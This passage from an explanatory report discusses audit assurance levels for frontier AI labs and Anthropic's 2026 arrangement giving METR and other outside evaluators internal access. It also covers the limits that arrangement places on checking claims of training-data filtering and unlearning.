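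AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor could check a filter record against real data. Brundage and colleagues caution that auditors at this level assume the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company chooses which data the auditor sees, it could leave out midtraining data by accident or on purpose. An auditor would do better to draw documents at random from every dataset in the training log. AAL-2 also includes a check that the audited model is the one the company has deployed, which matters when the company has both an original and an unlearned version.

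The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. All three dates depend on investment. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote auditing, including METR, so they have an interest in growing demand for audits.

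### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators to work alongside its staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has more freedom under this arrangement than it had in its earlier review of the report on automated research, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

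The arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the virology test OpenAI used on o3, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is the group best placed to judge a claim that biological knowledge was removed, but it has the least access and the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding both after the review.

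It is less clear whether METR can see training data and methods. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Filter records and unlearning methods are not on that list, so METR could presumably ask for them. But METR has the same access as the risk assessment teams, so if those teams work from summaries of the training data, METR may have to as well.

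Two of the exclusions, customer data and architecture, could make a claim of removal harder to check. Anthropic lists user data among the training data for Opus 5.5, so the ban on customer data might prevent an evaluator from examining part of the training set. Without details of the architecture, an evaluator might not know that a model had removable parameters like those in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, and might test the model only with those parameters turned off. An evaluator would also need the model's size to compare the computing used with the length of the training run, and Anthropic may count size as part of the architecture.

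Anthropic restricts the architectural details it shares with evaluators because they may also work with its competitors, and METR works with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team keeps its work separate from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

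Another objection concerns independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less independent than METR because it is Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards.

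Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They could check one filter record, but the 1,000 hours of reading in the earlier sampling example would occupy all six full-time for about four weeks.

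OpenAI had not presented its own plan when Tom's Hardware reported on Anthropic's. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for all developers: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Openness about access limits would help readers judge a claim of removal even if the filter record stayed secret, because they would learn whether an evaluator had been allowed to see it.
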